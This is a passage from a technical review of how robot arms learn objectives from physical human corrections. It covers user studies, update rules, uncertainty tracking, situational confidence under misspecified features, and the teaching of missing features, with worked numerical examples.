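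The survey results also favored the learning robot. On a seven-point scale, participants rated it 5.10 for understanding how they wanted the task done, against 1.70 for the impedance robot. It also scored higher for needing little correction (5.10 against 1.25) and for collaboration (4.80 against 1.80). The differences were very clear even though these tests were based on ten people rather than 120 runs.

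Participants rated the two robots about equally on how easy it was to anticipate their response to a correction. The impedance robot scored 4.90 and the learning robot 4.70, a difference well within chance. One participant commented that after a hard enough push the learning robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode". Trying a task a second time helped slightly with the impedance robot but not with the learning one, which may mean that impedance control is easier to get used to. Still, the study gives little sign that learning makes a robot harder to anticipate, though a sample of ten could easily miss a moderate difference.

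Impedance control was a fairly weak baseline, since almost any method that lets a push affect the robot's motion for a while after it ends should reduce the person's effort. In the exoskeleton study, deforming the path cut people's effort by about half without changing an objective. Only the simulations compared learning with deformation, so it is unclear how much of the participants' reduction in effort came from learning the objective.

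### When every push is a lesson

Before each task, the researchers showed participants the path the robot would take and the path it was supposed to take, and told them to correct the robot with as little contact as possible. The researchers chose the objective themselves because nobody can measure how far a robot falls short of a preference that exists only in someone's head. But this design also guaranteed much of what the method assumes.

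Most importantly, every participant had been told that the robot was wrong, so every deliberate push was an attempt to teach it. Nobody pushed the arm for another reason, such as to move it away from a guest's elbow or to reach past it for the sugar. The study shows that the robot can learn from pushes people intend as lessons, but not that most pushes in ordinary life are intended that way.

In the earlier example, one push raised the probability that the laptop mattered from 10 to 35 percent. Suppose instead that half of all pushes have nothing to do with the laptop, and that such pushes are equally likely (say, 50 percent) whether it matters or not. The same push would then raise the probability only to 18 percent. The full model could include this possibility, but the fast rule has no term for it. An engineer could lower α to make the robot more cautious, but the robot would then also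 learn more slowly from people who are trying to teach it.

A person may deliberately push a robot off a bad path even when the robot's objective is correct. The robot finds its path with an optimizer that searches locally, so it may miss a path that would score better under that objective. The push would then be a response to a search error, but the rule would still change the objective's weights.

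The study also made the objective easy to learn. The desired path came from the robot's own features with a different weight, so the robot could always represent the correct objective, whereas people's own wishes may not fit those features at all. The robot also had only one weight to learn in each task, so it could not attribute a push to the wrong feature. Participants could therefore confirm that the robot learned the intended change, but not that it could have worked out which feature they meant to correct.

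Jain and colleagues came closer to testing people's own preferences. They told seven users to keep giving feedback until satisfied with the robot's top-ranked trajectory, then had them rate the results. On the grocery robot, training took an average of five and a half minutes per task. Users' ratings of their own trajectories differed from their ratings of other people's by an average of 0.6 points on a five-point scale, which suggests that their tastes varied a little. The study shows that the method can learn preferences that a researcher didn't set. But these users, too, were there to train a robot, so they meant their feedback as teaching from the start.

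Some user studies still assign participants an objective. In the user study of spoken corrections in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, participants saw the robot's current trajectory next to a goal trajectory that the researchers had computed from a chosen reward.

A much larger collection of physical corrections has the same limitation. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) draws on a study in which 120 people supervised a seven-joint arm and made 3,585 corrections. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their feedback and that they would earn a bonus for its successes, but it followed preset waypoints and everyone received the full bonus. People made their first corrections at many different points along the arm's path, so the data can show much about when people step in. But the participants, like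 those in the 2017 study, thought they were teaching. Because the arm never learned from them, the data cannot show whether learning would have given them what they wanted.

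## Which part of a push the person meant

Even when a person pushes a robot to teach it, the push usually changes more than they intended. Someone who presses the robot's hand down to bring a cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup or pull it towards themselves. The update rule described above treats all of these changes as deliberate, so the robot can learn to tilt cups from a person who only wanted them lower. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, a change in the objective that the person did not mean to cause.

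Some of these side effects come from clumsiness. A robot's hand can move in three directions and turn about three axes, and few people could control all six while pressing on it. Other side effects come from the scene. In an example from Ngui and colleagues, a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, which also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Even if the person had a steadier hand, any of these changes could have been the reason for the drag.

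### Updating one weight at a time

In a 2018 paper, Bajcsy, Losey and two colleagues explain that real users do not isolate exactly what the robot was doing wrong (the abstract appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave*, 2018). Their simple remedy is to find the feature that the push changed most, in either direction, and update only its weight.

In the earlier example, a push raised closeness to the table by 0.4 and closeness to the person by 0.15. With α = 0.5, updating both weights gave (0.2, 0.075). The one-feature rule sets the smaller change to zero:

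(0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.4, 0) = (0.2, 0)

The robot still learns to carry the cup lower, but it no longer goes out of its way to pass near the person.

Losey and colleagues derive the rule from a model of someone who wants to change a single weight. If that weight rose slightly, the robot's best path would change, and so would the features along it. Call the resulting direction of change Jᵢ for weight i. A perfect teacher's push would change the features in exactly this direction, and a real person's push should do so roughly:

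P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ e^|Jᵢ · ΔΦ|

The robot then chooses the weight that makes the observed change, ΔΦ, most likely. Finding Jᵢ requires working out how the best path responds to each weight, which takes too long during a push, so the researchers assumed that each weight mainly affects its own feature. Jᵢ is then (1, 0) for the table and (0, 1) for the person. The scores are 0.4 for the table and 0.15 for the person, and the robot only has to pick the weight whose feature changed most.

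### When the largest change is the accident

This comparison makes sense only if the features have comparable scales. Suppose a robot measured height in centimeters and tilt in radians. A push that lowered the cup by 20 cm and tilted it by half a radian, or about 29 degrees, would count as 20 for height and 0.5 for tilt, so the robot would conclude that the person meant to change the height, even if the coffee spilled. Losey and colleagues avoid this by normalizing the features to have the same sensitivity.

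The rule also assumes that the person intends only one correction at any moment, though the intention can change during the task. If someone lowers the cup and then straightens it, the robot updates a different weight each time. If they do both in one movement, the robot ignores one of the two corrections at every step.

Even with normalized features and a single intention, the one-feature rule can update the wrong weight. Suppose the person wants the cup lower and doesn't care how close it comes to them, so the correct weights are (0.5, 0). They reach across the table and press down, but the arm swings towards them more than it drops. The feature changes are 0.15 for the table and 0.4 for the person. The one-feature rule gives (0, 0.2), so the robot learns only from the accidental movement. Updating both weights gives (0.075, 0.2), which includes the same mistake but also moves the table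 weight slightly towards its correct value.

The robot's estimate started 0.50 away from the correct weights. After this push, it is 0.54 away under the one-feature rule and 0.47 away if both weights change. With the original push, where the larger change was the intended one, the distances are 0.30 and 0.31. In these two examples, compared with changing both weights, the one-feature rule leaves the estimate 0.07 further away when it chooses the wrong feature and only 0.01 closer when it chooses the right one. The rule therefore depends on people's accidental changes usually being smaller than their intended ones.

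### A simulated person with an unsteady hand

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in a simulation where a point robot carried coffee across a plane. The simulation used the same correct weights, 0.5 for closeness to the table and 0 for closeness to the person, and the robot started with both at 0. When the simulated person guided the robot perfectly, the two rules produced identical behavior because the corrections had no side effects to filter out.

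The researchers then made the person's corrections noisy and biased towards the person's own body. Over 100 simulations, this person had to correct the all-features robot during an average of 5.24 time steps and the one-feature robot during 3.56, about a third fewer. The all-features robot wrongly learned early on to stay close to the person, who then had to make more corrections to undo this.

The simulation suited the one-feature rule because only one weight needed to change and the simulated person never meant to correct anything else. The result shows that the rule can filter out accidents of this kind, but not how often they occur when real people push a robot.

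### Twelve people and two tasks

The researchers therefore ran a second user study on their seven-joint arm, with twelve people from the Berkeley community, eleven of whom had technical backgrounds. The robot took a cup from the participant and put it on the table. In one task, only the weight on distance from the table was wrong, so the robot carried the cup too high. In the other, the weight on the cup's angle was also wrong, so the robot held the cup at a bad angle as well. Each participant did both tasks with both rules, after seeing the robot's initial path and the desired one.

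| | Only the table weight was wrong | Both weights were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Match between learned and correct weights** | No significant difference | Better with one feature at a time |
| **Cup angle on the final learned path** | Better with one feature at a time | Better with one feature at a time |
| **Table distance on the final learned path** | Better with all features at once | Better with one feature at a time |
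| **Updates in the wrong direction** | Fewer with one feature at a time | Fewer with one feature at a time |

The results for the simpler task are surprising, because its single wrong weight fits the rule's assumption best and the simulation had found a clear benefit in such a case. With real people, the rule protected the cup angle, which had been right from the start, but the one-feature robot learned the table distance less well than the all-features robot (p < 0.001). This may be because pushes often tilted the cup more than they lowered it. The one-feature robot would then have learned nothing about the table, while the all-features robot would have kept adjusting both weights. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule becomes more useful as the teaching task gets more complex, but they leave open which rule is better for simple tasks.

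A robot that changes one weight at a time would make fewer wrong-direction updates even if it picked the weight at random, because it makes fewer updates of every kind. The better final weights in the harder task are stronger evidence than the drop in wrong-direction updates, because fewer updates alone would not bring the weights closer to the right values.

On a seven-point survey, participants rated the one-feature robot as less likely to learn something wrong that they then had to undo (F = 10.35, p < 0.01) and better at updating what they had meant to correct (p = 0.031). Their ratings of how successfully they had taught the robot and how easy its mistakes were to undo did not differ significantly. Neither did the time they spent pushing or the force they used, so the rule changed what the robot learned without measurably reducing people's work.

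The researchers told participants which rule the robot was using and how it worked, but not how to teach it. This may have affected the ratings, and people may also have pushed more carefully when they knew only the largest change would count. Someone who pushes a robot at home may know nothing about its learning rule.

### Keeping track of how sure the robot is

The one-feature rule attributes each push to a single feature, although a push often favors one explanation without excluding the others. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, let every weight change but had the robot track its uncertainty about each one. They used a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating unknown quantities from noisy measurements, and treated each correction as a measurement of the weights.

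The filter stores an estimate and a variance for each weight, and a large variance means the robot is unsure. The full version also tracks how errors in different weights are related, and allows people's preferences to drift slightly over time. Without those additions, the update for a single weight is

K = P · H / (H² · P + N)

new weight = old weight + K × (change in the feature)

new variance = (1 − K · H) × P

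P is the current variance, N is the variance of the noise in people's corrections, and H measures how strongly the feature responds when its weight changes. H contains the same information as the Jᵢ that the one-feature rule approximates. K replaces the fixed learning rate α, so the robot can change a weight it is unsure about more than one it knows well.

In Losey and O'Malley's example, a person pushes a robot arm carrying coffee away from a laptop, and because a table is nearby, the robot learns to avoid both objects. Suppose the push reduces closeness to each object by 0.5. Both weights start at 0 with a variance of 1, and N is 0.25. H is 1 for the laptop but 0.2 for the table, because changing the table's weight would barely alter the path in this scene.

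| | Gain K | New weight | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Laptop** | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| **Table** | 0.69 | −0.34 | 0.86 |

The two weights are now similar, but the robot has much stronger evidence for the first. A second push of the same kind would reduce the variances to 0.11 and 0.76. A robot that stored only the weights would treat the table as nearly as important as the laptop.

While a person is still available to correct it, the robot can use the variances to choose a starting position where the uncertain feature matters, such as one closer to the table, and see whether the person objects. Once nobody is there to correct it, it can consider weights one standard deviation above and below its estimates and plan for the worst case. A designer could also let a weight affect the plan only when its variance is small enough.

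Cautious planning may not give people what they want. In the example, the cautious robot is unsure about the table and avoids it, but the person may have wanted the coffee to cross it. The robot then makes the same detour that unintended learning would have caused.

The variances can also be misleading. In this filter they depend on the scene and the assumed noise, not on what the person does, so they shrink even if two pushes contradict each other. If a person accidentally pulls the cup towards themselves with every push, the robot will become more confident in the wrong weight.

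Losey and O'Malley tested the method only on simulated people. Each simulated person corrected only the point on the path that was farthest from where it should be, which violated the filter's assumptions about noise. The filter still learned faster than an update with a single learning rate for all the weights. Choosing informative scenes helped most when the robot's estimate of one weight was already fairly certain and its estimate of the other was not.

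The robot can also say what it is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes how robots that learn from demonstrations, which can be ambiguous in much the same way, can do this. If people's demonstrations pass a laptop at varying distances, the laptop may not matter to them, or they may have failed to show that it does. The robot identifies features that the demonstrations leave unclear and asks for new demonstrations that address them. In a user study with a real arm, people gave more informative demonstrations when the robot explained which feature it was unsure about than when they had no guidance or only watched it move. But people have to stop and answer the robot, which they don't have to do when they push it.

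### Pushes that make sense only together

Sometimes a person can't correct a robot without causing a side effect they don't want. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table, and a person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push in isolation infers that the bag's shape doesn't matter. The one-feature rule would not reliably prevent this mistake, because the push might change the bag's shape more than any other feature.

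The researchers had the robot judge the whole sequence instead. For each objective it considers possible, the robot adds up how good the path is after every push and subtracts a penalty for the person's effort. It then compares the total with the best total possible under that objective in the same number of pushes. If the person wants to protect the bag, squeezing it briefly and then restoring it is about the best they can do. If they don't care about the bag, the effort of restoring its shape is wasted, so that objective explains the sequence poorly.

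Nine people each corrected the two arms in five runs, and the robot had to identify their assigned objective from three candidates. It was right 82 percent of the time when it used the sequence of pushes, 53 percent when it used only the final path, and 31 percent when it treated each push separately, which is no better than guessing. In a browser simulation with 15 other people, the final path was about as informative as the sequence when there was one robot to correct, but much less informative when there were two. The order of the pushes therefore seems to matter most when people can't fix everything at once. The method has to calculate the best sequence for each candidate objective in advance, which is easier with three candidates than with a continuous range of weights.

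### Training the update rule on likely mistakes

In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) changed the update rule. They pointed out that learning one weight at a time filters out some errors but slows learning. Their method adds a correction term to the ordinary update, which adjusts all the weights at once. A neural network learns this term before the robot interacts with real people, by training on simulated people who push imprecisely. The training rewards updates that bring the estimated weights closer to the correct ones.

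Twelve people then taught a seven-joint arm three tasks, each with three or four features. With StROL, they spent less time correcting the robot than with the one-feature rule, and the robot's final path was closer to the one they were supposed to teach. Some participants gave up after a few corrections with the one-feature rule.

StROL's advantage depends partly on its designers knowing which objectives people are likely to have. They give the network a list of these objectives, and it learns to interpret ambiguous pushes in favour of them. For two of the three tasks in the study, the correct objective was on the list. In simulations where the list was wrong, StROL did about as well as the older rules. Mehta and colleagues warn that if the network's correction is too strong, it can stop people from teaching an objective the designers did not expect.

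*TATIC* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2026) sorts brief pushes into five commands (guide, yield, slow, stop and switch target) instead of updating any weights. It scored 0.904 out of 1 for recognizing these commands.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

These methods all start from a movement of the arm, which almost always changes several features. Ngui and colleagues proposed letting people change the scene instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves the laptop, until the motion is acceptable. The path's length, the arm's speed and its posture stay the same, so none of them can explain the correction. The person works in extended reality, where a virtual arm can pass over a virtual laptop without damaging anything.

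The system builds a new feature, such as a penalty for being above the laptop, from a series of scenes or arm positions that runs from bad to good. It does not just adjust the weight of an existing feature.

The researchers tested this on a scene with a cup next to the laptop, where the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. When they taught the robot by moving its arm away, every model they tried learned a penalty around both objects, because moving away from one also meant moving away from the other. When they moved the laptop and left the cup in place, a model that was given each object's position relative to the robot's hand directly learned a penalty close to the correct one. Two others had to work out such relations from a graph of the scene, and they penalized too wide an area. An earlier method failed to connect the penalty with the laptop because its inputs described too little of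 the scene.

Moving an object shows which object matters, but not fully why. Someone who slides the laptop out of the arm's path also moves it away from the cup and perhaps closer to the table's edge. They may want the robot to avoid all laptops, all electronics, or only open laptops. In a real kitchen, a person might move the laptop just to make room for the coffee, without wanting the robot to learn anything from it.

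Moving the laptop would not by itself teach a robot to avoid it only when carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues tested that rule by moving the arm instead of editing the scene, and by adding an equal number of closed-cup examples in which every position was equally acceptable. On closed cups, the two graph models came close to the correct result and did better than the model that had done best with the moved laptop. No single model was best at both telling the laptop from the cup beside it and telling open cups from closed ones.

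Ngui and colleagues generated all of the corrections themselves, so they knew which object to move and which closed-cup examples would complete the lesson. They also judged the results against penalties they had defined. They plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

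## Corrections the robot cannot explain

A robot can only work out which feature a person meant to correct if its objective can include that feature. Suppose an arm carries a cup of coffee at a tilt, and it can learn only the weight on closeness to the table. A person takes hold of the robot's hand and turns the cup upright. Whatever value the robot gives that weight, its objective will not include tilt. This is called misspecification, which means that no objective the robot can represent captures what the person wants.

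The robot still updates its objective after the correction. Turning the hand also lowers it a little, so closeness to the table rises by, say, 0.3. With α = 0.5, the ordinary update adds 0.15 to the weight on that feature. The robot then plans a lower path with the cup still tilted, and the person has to turn the hand again. If the second turn lifts the hand, the weight falls back. Updating only the feature that changed most would not help, because the cup's tilt, which the person cares about, is not one of the robot's features.

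*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case. A person pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also changes the cup's height, so the robot learns to move closer to the table. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) develops the method further and uses the tilted cup as an example. With the ordinary update, the weight on distance from the table took on values that nobody intended, and the arm's path oscillated.

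A designer could give the robot more features, but nobody can list in advance everything people will care about in their homes. Bobu and colleagues therefore wanted the robot to recognize when it does not understand a correction.

### Why a belief over known objectives does not help

A robot that keeps a probability for every objective on its list, instead of a single estimate, can still become confident in an objective that explains the correction poorly, because Bayes' rule only compares the listed objectives with one another. Suppose the robot considers two objectives, "the table matters" and "the table doesn't matter", and starts with even odds. The person's twist has a probability of 2 percent under the first and 1 percent under the second. Neither explains the twist well, but the first explains it twice as well, so its probability rises to 67 percent. A second twist of the same kind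 raises it to 80 percent. The result would be the same if the twist had a probability of 80 percent under the first objective and 40 percent under the second.

The Kalman filter described earlier has this problem too, because its variances shrink with each correction even if the person is correcting something that isn't on the list.

The robot also needs to consider the possibility that none of its objectives explains the push. Suppose that if the person's reasons have nothing to do with the table, the twist is one of four equally likely movements, so its probability under this third possibility is 25 percent. If all three possibilities start out equally likely, then after the twist the third rises to 89 percent and "the table matters" falls to 7 percent.

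### Measuring how efficient a push was

Bobu and colleagues added this possibility through a number, β, in the model of the noisily rational person:

P(uₕ | ξᵣ; θ, β) ∝ e^(β · (θ · Φ(ξₕ) − λ‖uₕ‖²))

As before, uₕ is the person's push, ξₕ is the intended trajectory, and the last term is the penalty for effort. Bobu and colleagues write costs instead of rewards, so their signs are reversed. If β is 0, every push is equally likely whatever the objective, so the robot learns nothing about the weights from a push. If β is very large, the person almost always makes the best possible push. Researchers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate β and called the estimate situational confidence. It indicates how well the robot's known features explain a given correction.

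Ideally, the robot would estimate β and θ together. Bobu and colleagues did this for complete demonstrations, which the robot could analyze afterwards. They used a grid of 19 sets of weights θ and nine values of β, and compared each demonstration with 1,500 sample trajectories. They gave every set of weights the same overall size, because doubling the weights and halving β would leave the probabilities unchanged.

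That calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the robot's arm, so the researchers used a shortcut for corrections. They assumed that a person first decides how the known features should change, then looks for the easiest push that will produce that change. The robot can therefore search for the push that would have caused the same feature changes with the least effort, and compare it with the actual push. If the person used much more effort than necessary, they were probably trying to change something other than those features.

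Write F for the squared effort of the actual push and F* for the least squared effort. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the push's probability is

−βλ(F − F*) + (k/2) · log β

where k is the number of independent directions in which the person can push. The first term favors a low β when the person wasted effort. The second favors a high β, because a more precise person's pushes cluster more tightly around the efficient one. At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives

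β = k / (2λ(F − F*))

Suppose the hand can move down or sideways, so k = 2, and let λ = 1. Only the downward part of a push changes how close the cup is to the table. A person pushes with 3 units of force down and 1 sideways, for a squared effort of 3² + 1² = 10. Pushing straight down with 3 units would have brought the cup just as close to the table, for a squared effort of 9. The confidence is 2 / (2 × 1) = 1.

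If the person instead pushes with 1 unit downwards and 3 sideways, the squared effort is still 10. But 1 unit straight down would have lowered the cup by the same amount, so the least squared effort is 1 and the confidence is 2 / (2 × 9) = 0.11. The confidence is also low when someone turns a cup upright, because most of their effort goes into twisting the cup, which doesn't bring it any closer to the table.

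The score also depends on how hard the person pushes. Doubling the strength of the first push gives 6 units downwards and 2 sideways. Its squared effort is 40 and the minimum is 36, so the confidence falls from 1 to 0.25. A firm push can therefore seem less well explained than a gentle one in the same direction.

### Scaling the update

A confidence score of 1 or 0.11 means little unless we know which scores are typical. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes whose purpose they knew, then fitted one curve to the scores of corrections the robot's features could explain and another to the scores of those they couldn't. If both kinds of correction are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule turns a new score into a probability, p, that the robot's features explain the correction. If a score of 1 is nine times as common among explained corrections as among unexplained ones, p is 0.9. The robot does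 this separately for each feature, because people often change several by accident.

The new update is the ordinary one multiplied by a factor s between 0 and 1:

new weights = old weights + α × s × ΔΦ

s = p · e^(θ · ΔΦ) / (p · e^(θ · ΔΦ) + (1 − p) · N)

N is the probability density of the feature change, ΔΦ, if the person was correcting something else. Bobu and colleagues modeled it as a bell curve centered on no change, with a parameter ν that sets its width. The factor s is the probability that the features explain the correction, given both the effort and the feature change.

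If p is 1, then s is 1 and the robot fully updates its objective. If p is 0, then s is 0 and the objective doesn't change, but the arm still yields to the person's hand, so the correction overrides only the current action. For values of p in between, the robot makes a partial update.

In the formula for s, θ stands for the new weights the robot is trying to find. The equation has no closed-form solution, so the robot must solve it numerically, for example with Newton's method. The table continues the example with α = 0.5, a starting weight of 0 and ν = π, so N = e^(−πΔΦ²). Each unit of downward force raises closeness to the table by 0.2, and the values of p are assumed.

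| | Mostly downward push | Mostly sideways push |
|---|---|---|
| **Force (down, sideways)** | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| **Situational confidence** | 1 | 0.11 |
| **Change in closeness to the table** | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Probability explained, from effort alone (p)** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Ordinary change in the weight** | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| **Scaled change in the weight** | +0.29 | +0.02 |

The robot learns almost everything from the downward push and very little from the sideways one. But if ν is extremely small or extremely large, N approaches zero and s approaches 1, so the robot learns from nearly every push again. Bobu and colleagues had to tune ν by hand and list this as a limitation. The choice of λ matters less if the engineer uses the same value for calibration, because it then rescales all the scores equally.

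### Two studies with a robot arm

To calibrate the method, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup. They told participants to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle, and to push only once while the arm was moving. The arm used impedance control and did not learn from the corrections.

The researchers then calculated what the confidence would have been if the robot had known different sets of features, so the same push could count as explained in one analysis and unexplained in another. Confidence was significantly higher for explained pushes (F = 9.91, p = 0.0017). It was close to zero for unexplained pushes and varied widely for explained ones, since some people pushed more efficiently than others. Unexplained pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot using the ordinary update would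 have learned from them.

The p-value probably overstates the evidence, as in the 2017 study, because the test had 521 error degrees of freedom but only 12 participants. Scores for explained corrections also varied widely, so a low score from one push is weak evidence that a feature is missing.

In the second study, 12 people corrected a robot that was learning as they pushed. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Everyone did all four tasks with both the ordinary and the scaled update, without knowing how either worked. When the feature was missing, the researchers also told participants to correct any new mistakes the robot made.

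| | The robot had the feature | The robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Regret (difference from the desired path's features)** | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with the scaled update (p = 0.001) |
| **Total movement of the weights during learning** | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Less with the scaled update (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also rated the scaled update as better at avoiding unintended learning (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of whether the robot completed the task correctly and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly between the methods. This makes sense, because neither robot could learn about a feature it didn't have. The scaled update kept the robot from learning something false about the table, but the robot would still carry the cup tilted on the next trip.

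The study's conditions also favored the calibration, because the robot's model of an unexplained push came from people correcting the same kind of arm, and cup height and cup angle were among the features they corrected. It is unclear how well the fitted curves would work for a different arm or for a preference that was not part of the calibration.

### When the wrong feature fits

The method's most serious failure occurs when a known feature happens to explain a correction that the person made for another reason. Bobu and colleagues found this with complete demonstrations rather than pushes. They asked 12 people to guide a robot's hand from a shelf to a table while keeping the cup away from their bodies. The robot had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and closeness to a laptop, but none for distance from a person.

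The method worked from one starting position, where the robot correctly had low confidence in every objective. From another, some people's paths avoided both their bodies and the laptop, and the robot became confident that they wanted it to avoid the laptop. Other people's paths from there avoided their bodies but not the laptop, and these left the robot with low confidence. When the robot considered all 12 demonstrations together, its confidence stayed fairly low, though it still somewhat favored avoiding the laptop.

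The formula for pushes has the same weakness, because it measures how well a push fits a known feature, not why the person made it. If the host pushes the arm away from a guest's elbow, and that push is also the easiest way to move it away from the laptop, the robot will score the push highly and learn to avoid laptops.

The robot can also make the opposite mistake and have low confidence when it has the right feature but a poor model of how people would demonstrate it. Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate keeping the cup close to the table. The robot's feature for this added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best trajectory dropped straight to the table and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration left the robot unsure what they wanted. It identified the right objective only after combining all 12 demonstrations.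 Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of human behavior.

Giving the robot more features makes false explanations more likely, because some combination of weights will often fit the person's input. Bobu and colleagues consider this the biggest limitation of their work. The robot may mistake a missing feature for slight clumsiness by the person, and only more varied input can distinguish the two. A robot that sees people avoid their own bodies from many starting positions will eventually see them pass over the laptop, but a single correction doesn't provide that variety.

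### Discarding, asking and handing back control

Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot working close to a person could discard a correction it can't explain and continue with its task. They suggest that a robot sharing a task with a person, such as carrying an object, instead stop and ask for clarification when the most probable β is below a set threshold for every objective on its list.

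The robot's confidence can be low in two different situations. If a person pushes the arm away from an elbow and no known feature explains the movement, the robot is right to discard the correction, because the person wanted nothing to change afterwards. If the person is turning a tilted cup upright, discarding the correction means they will have to make it again tomorrow. The effort formula cannot distinguish these cases. The robot can do so by asking the person, although this interrupts them.

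Even a robot that doesn't use the correction to update its objective still yields to the push. This fits Milli and colleagues' advice to make robots err on the side of obedience.

A robot can also hand over control and watch. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) studied robots that guess what a person steering them is trying to do and then help. If the person has a goal the robot doesn't know, its help gets in the way. The robot in this study detects the problem, returns control to the person, observes the task and adds the new goal to its list. In a case study and a user study, this method worked better than earlier ones when the goal was unknown and still performed well when it was known.

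### Teaching the missing feature

The most ambitious remedy is for the robot to learn the feature it lacks. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) uses low situational confidence to trigger this learning. When the robot cannot explain a push, it asks the person for "feature traces", which are movements that start where the missing feature is strongest and end where it is absent. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in several directions and from different heights.

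Even a short trace contains a lot of information. The feature should decrease along the trace, so each position should score higher than every later one. A trace with 39 positions, the average in the experiments, gives 741 such comparisons, and ten such traces give 7,410. The robot also assumes that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. It trains a small neural network to satisfy these comparisons. The network takes in the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects and produces a number between 0 and 1. The training allows for some comparisons to be wrong, because people's hands are unsteady.

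After learning the new feature from the traces, the robot adds it to its objective with a weight of 0 and returns to the push it couldn't explain. The push now changes a feature the robot knows, so the ordinary update can adjust that feature's weight. For the laptop, the weight becomes negative and the robot plans a path around it.

Bobu and colleagues compared this with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the objective from complete demonstrations. An expert provided the training data for three tasks on a real robot arm. In each task, the robot already knew two features, one of which was irrelevant, and lacked a third. Although the demonstrations contained more positions, the objectives learned from traces were closer to the correct ones at every amount of data tested (F = 335.5, p < 0.0001). They also led to better paths between 100 random pairs of starting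 points and goals. The robot has to learn both what matters and how much it matters from a demonstration, whereas a trace isolates a single feature.

Twelve other people then taught three features in a simulator, using a cursor to drag a virtual arm through ten traces per feature. Their features were much better than random and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.0964), though the researchers had expected some loss of quality. Even with these features, the learned objectives were more accurate than those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. However, an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights, so the comparison was not entirely between novices and experts.

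These results show that people can teach a feature once someone has told them what it is. Bobu and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that anyone who corrects a robot knows what they were trying to correct, so it is still unclear whether a person who has just pushed a robot could identify and teach the feature behind the push. All 12 users also had technical backgrounds. Some preferences, such as wanting to feel comfortable near the robot, may be too abstract to demonstrate by moving its arm.

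The traces can also be ambiguous. Bobu and colleagues had trouble training on positions and orientations together because some of them happened to vary together, so they used one or the other. When Ngui and colleagues tested Bobu's earlier method on the laptop with a cup beside it, traces made by moving the arm could not separate the two objects. The robot also asks for traces only when its confidence is low, so it won't ask if it has confidently but wrongly concluded that a person who was protecting their body wanted to protect the laptop.

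*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to robots that learn before they start working. People teach each feature separately with traces and then use demonstrations to show how to combine them.

### Newer ways to find and fill the gaps

Spoken corrections allow a different test for missing features. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a language model compares the person's words with the robot's list of features and answers yes or no to whether the list is sufficient. If it isn't, the model names a new feature and writes the code to measure it. The person doesn't need to give traces, but they still have to demonstrate the task so that the robot can learn the weights. The test also requires words, so it doesn't work for a silent push.

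Experiments in that paper suggest that adding features is not always enough. In simulated navigation tasks, the researchers tested an older system that could only add features, scoring its behavior from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). It scored 1.00 when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow, such as one that covered a single hot appliance when the person wanted the robot to avoid all of them.

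Other recent work looks for features that the robot has but people have not taught clearly. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot names such a feature and asks for new demonstrations of it. The robot learned a better objective only when it gave those demonstrations more influence over the named feature and less over the others. When it weighted all the demonstrations equally, the objective got slightly worse.

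Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, replaced the new demonstrations with a choice between two motions. Their robot keeps what it learned about clearly taught features, discards what it inferred about unclear ones, and shows the person two motions that differ mainly in the unclear features. In simulation, this method performed 13 percent better than a standard one after five questions, and up to 30.8 percent better in the most favorable case. In a study with 12 people, the robot learned more accurately with this method, and also when it told people which feature to focus on. Combining the two worked best. But the researchers had given the robot the correct list of unclear features, and a mistake in that list would affect the questions it asks.

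Both methods assume that every important feature is already on the robot's list of candidates. They could help a robot that has a feature for laptops but is unsure whether it matters. A robot with no feature for tilt would not ask about it, however many times the person had turned the cup upright.

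## Whether a correction shows the best behavior or only a better one

A robot that has the right features still has to decide how to interpret a corrected motion. Suppose a person grabs the robot's arm when the coffee is almost over the keyboard, lifts the cup high, pulls it back and carries it around the laptop. The robot could treat this motion as an example of ideal behavior, as better than the motion it replaced, or as a recovery from a bad position.

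### One rescue, three lessons

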